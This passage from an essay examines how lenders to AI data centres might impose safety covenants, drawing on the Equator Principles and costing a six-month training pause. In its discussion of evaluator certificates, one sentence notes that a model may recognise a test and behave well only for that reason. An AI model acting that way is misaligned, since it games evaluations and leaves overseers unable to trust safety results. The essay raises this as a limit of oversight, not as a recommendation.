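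The special-purpose vehicle could not keep such a promise itself, because it owns the building but has no say over what the tenant trains there. The lender would have to require the vehicle to put the condition in the lease. If the tenant was a specialised computing firm such as CoreWeave, that firm would have to pass the condition on to its own customers. The condition could also be attached to a backstop. Google could make its guarantee of Anthropic's rent depend on safety testing, but Anthropic might not want a competitor to judge its models. It would be simplest to attach the condition to a loan made directly to the developer, though developers seem to take few of these.

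Banks pay independent engineers to check construction before they release the next instalment of a loan. They could similarly ask for an outside evaluator's certificate for an AI model, without having to understand the model themselves. Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators embedded in the company, according to Zvi. A certificate would still prove less than an engineer's report, since a model may recognise a test and behave well for that reason. Anthropic's prospectus calls this a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

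If the developer broke the covenant, the lender could withhold the next instalment, raise the interest rate, demand full repayment or take over the data centre. Withholding money would work best, because it would keep new chips from being installed. Taking over a finished data centre would achieve much less, because the lender would want rent and would find another tenant, perhaps a less careful developer, to train models on the same chips.

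Lenders would usually rather waive a safety covenant than enforce it, because declaring a default could turn a loan that is being repaid into a loss. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason to check on the borrower. After a sale, hundreds of bondholders would have to agree on what to do about a safety test, and few of them would have bought the bonds with that in mind.

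The best places to seek a safety covenant may be the institutions whose money funds the loans. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* explains that pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most of the money in private credit. Some European pension funds already exclude weapons producers and could ask their credit managers for conditions on AI as well. Late 2026 was a good time to ask because many borrowers had few alternatives, but lenders seem to have used this to get higher interest. One fund acting alone would probably lose the deal, so much would depend on how many lenders joined in, as with coal. American banks would also have to treat the covenant as protection against loss, because the federal order on fair banking discourages refusals that look political.

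### The Equator Principles

Banks have already agreed on common lending conditions that go beyond repayment. Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles in June 2003, after campaigners criticised banks for financing destructive dams, mines and pipelines. Well over a hundred institutions have since joined. The current version applies to project finance for projects that cost at least $10 million, so it can cover data centres.

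A bank first sorts the project by its likely environmental and social harm. For the most harmful projects, the borrower must assess the damage, consult the people affected and draw up a plan to limit the harm, and an independent consultant reviews the work. The plan becomes a covenant in the loan. If the borrower breaks it, the bank normally works with the borrower to fix the breach, and can declare a default if that fails.

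This could be a useful model for AI. A shared standard makes it harder for a borrower to escape a condition by switching banks, and the conditions apply while the borrower still needs the money. But the banks took their environmental standards from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, which had years of experience with such projects. There is no comparable standard for a safe AI model.

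The principles are also about a project's effects on its surroundings, which for a data centre means water, power and noise. They do not address what happens when a model trained there is copied to computers on another continent. In the United States and other rich countries with strong environmental laws, the principles mostly require borrowers to obey local law. A similar rule for AI would add little in places with few laws on training models.

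The Equator Principles have a mixed record even for ordinary projects. Several banks that had adopted them lent money for the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux opposed because it crosses the Missouri River just upstream of their reservation. In 2017 ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan after protests, but the pipeline still opened. Four of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan, left the principles in 2024. Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG, the three banks reported to be cautious about data centres, have all adopted the principles, so they at least know how to run such a system.

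### A six-month pause in training

Loans can also make it more expensive for a developer to be careful. Suppose a special-purpose vehicle borrows $6 billion at 8 percent to build and equip a campus used only for training AI models. It repays the loan over five years in equal monthly payments of $122 million. An AI developer pays the vehicle $150 million a month in rent and covers the running costs. The vehicle keeps $365 million in reserve, enough for three months of loan payments.

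Now the developer finds something alarming in a new model and stops all training for six months. The vehicle still owes its lenders $730 million over that time. Who bears the cost depends on the contract:

| Contract | What happens during the pause |
|---|---|
| Rent due whether or not the developer uses the chips | Developer pays $900 million for idle machines; lenders receive every payment |
| Developer may suspend rent; another company provides a backstop | Reserve covers three months; the other company pays the remaining $365 million |
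| Developer may suspend rent; no backstop | Reserve covers three months; the vehicle defaults in the fourth |

In the first case, the developer has a $900 million incentive not to pause. In the other two cases, it can pause at lower cost, but lenders will charge more or refuse the deal because the tenant has the kind of exit that worried them in late 2026. If lenders respond to that worry by insisting on rent that is due even during a pause, they will make pausing more expensive without having considered safety.

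Anthropic's actual contracts are much larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available. Six months would cost $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could still use some of this computing power, because the chips that train models can usually also answer customers' questions. A remote training campus might be harder to convert, since many customers need quick responses from a nearby data centre.

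A pause in releases would also reduce revenue. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. By the end of a six-month pause, Anthropic would have no models that new. Customers would still use the older ones, but some would switch to competitors that had kept releasing models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that fixed infrastructure costs combined with slow growth could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

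Anthropic could probably afford to pause anyway. Zvi estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, about seven times its six-month SpaceX bill. A developer with similar contracts but less cash would be under much more pressure. The danger is greatest when a developer is already short of money, because it might then release a model it would otherwise have tested for longer.

Lenders could reduce this pressure by planning for a pause. In the example, doubling the reserve would cover all six months of loan payments. If the vehicle borrowed the extra $365 million at 8 percent and earned 4 percent on it, the larger reserve would cost about $15 million a year, less than 1 percent of the rent. Refilling it after a full pause would take more than two years of the vehicle's surplus. The contract would also have to distinguish a safety pause from a shortage of customers, because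 a struggling developer might claim a safety pause to escape rent it could not pay. An outside evaluator could confirm the reason. Lenders would accept such a clause more readily than a covenant that threatens default, because it improves their chance of being repaid when the developer stops.

### Money from other sources

If every lender refused to lend to the five large technology companies, their operations would still bring in about $708 billion in 2026, nearly nine-tenths of what they plan to spend. They would have to stop paying dividends and buying back shares. Alphabet and Microsoft could pay for all their planned spending from their own income, according to The Irish Times. Amazon would have to cut its spending by about a quarter, and Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, by more than half, unless they had other money to draw on. A lending boycott would therefore do little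 to stop Google's AI programme but could seriously hinder OpenAI, one of its competitors.

Developers can also sell shares. The $81.3 billion from Anthropic's public offering would pay for almost ten of the 200-megawatt campuses outright. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, but a developer with rising revenue and eager investors could accept that. Sovereign wealth funds could also invest, as Singapore's GIC already has in Anthropic. Specialised computing firms have fewer options. When Nebius could not go ahead with a bond sale in September, it turned to Citigroup the next month for a $3.5 billion secured loan, according to SGGP. A firm like CoreWeave can't easily sell shares at a good price while investors expect it to default, so it would suffer most if the banks also withdrew.

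Governments could replace private lenders where they consider AI important enough. In China, state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money that investors put into venture funds in 2024, ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports, and the central bank is encouraging banks to lend to AI companies. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that Chinese construction would therefore continue even if investors lost confidence, while American construction would shrink. That is probably overstated, because Chinese developers also use some private loans. In November, new American restrictions on access to chips put on hold billions of dollars in loans to Chinese firms, according to The Business Times.
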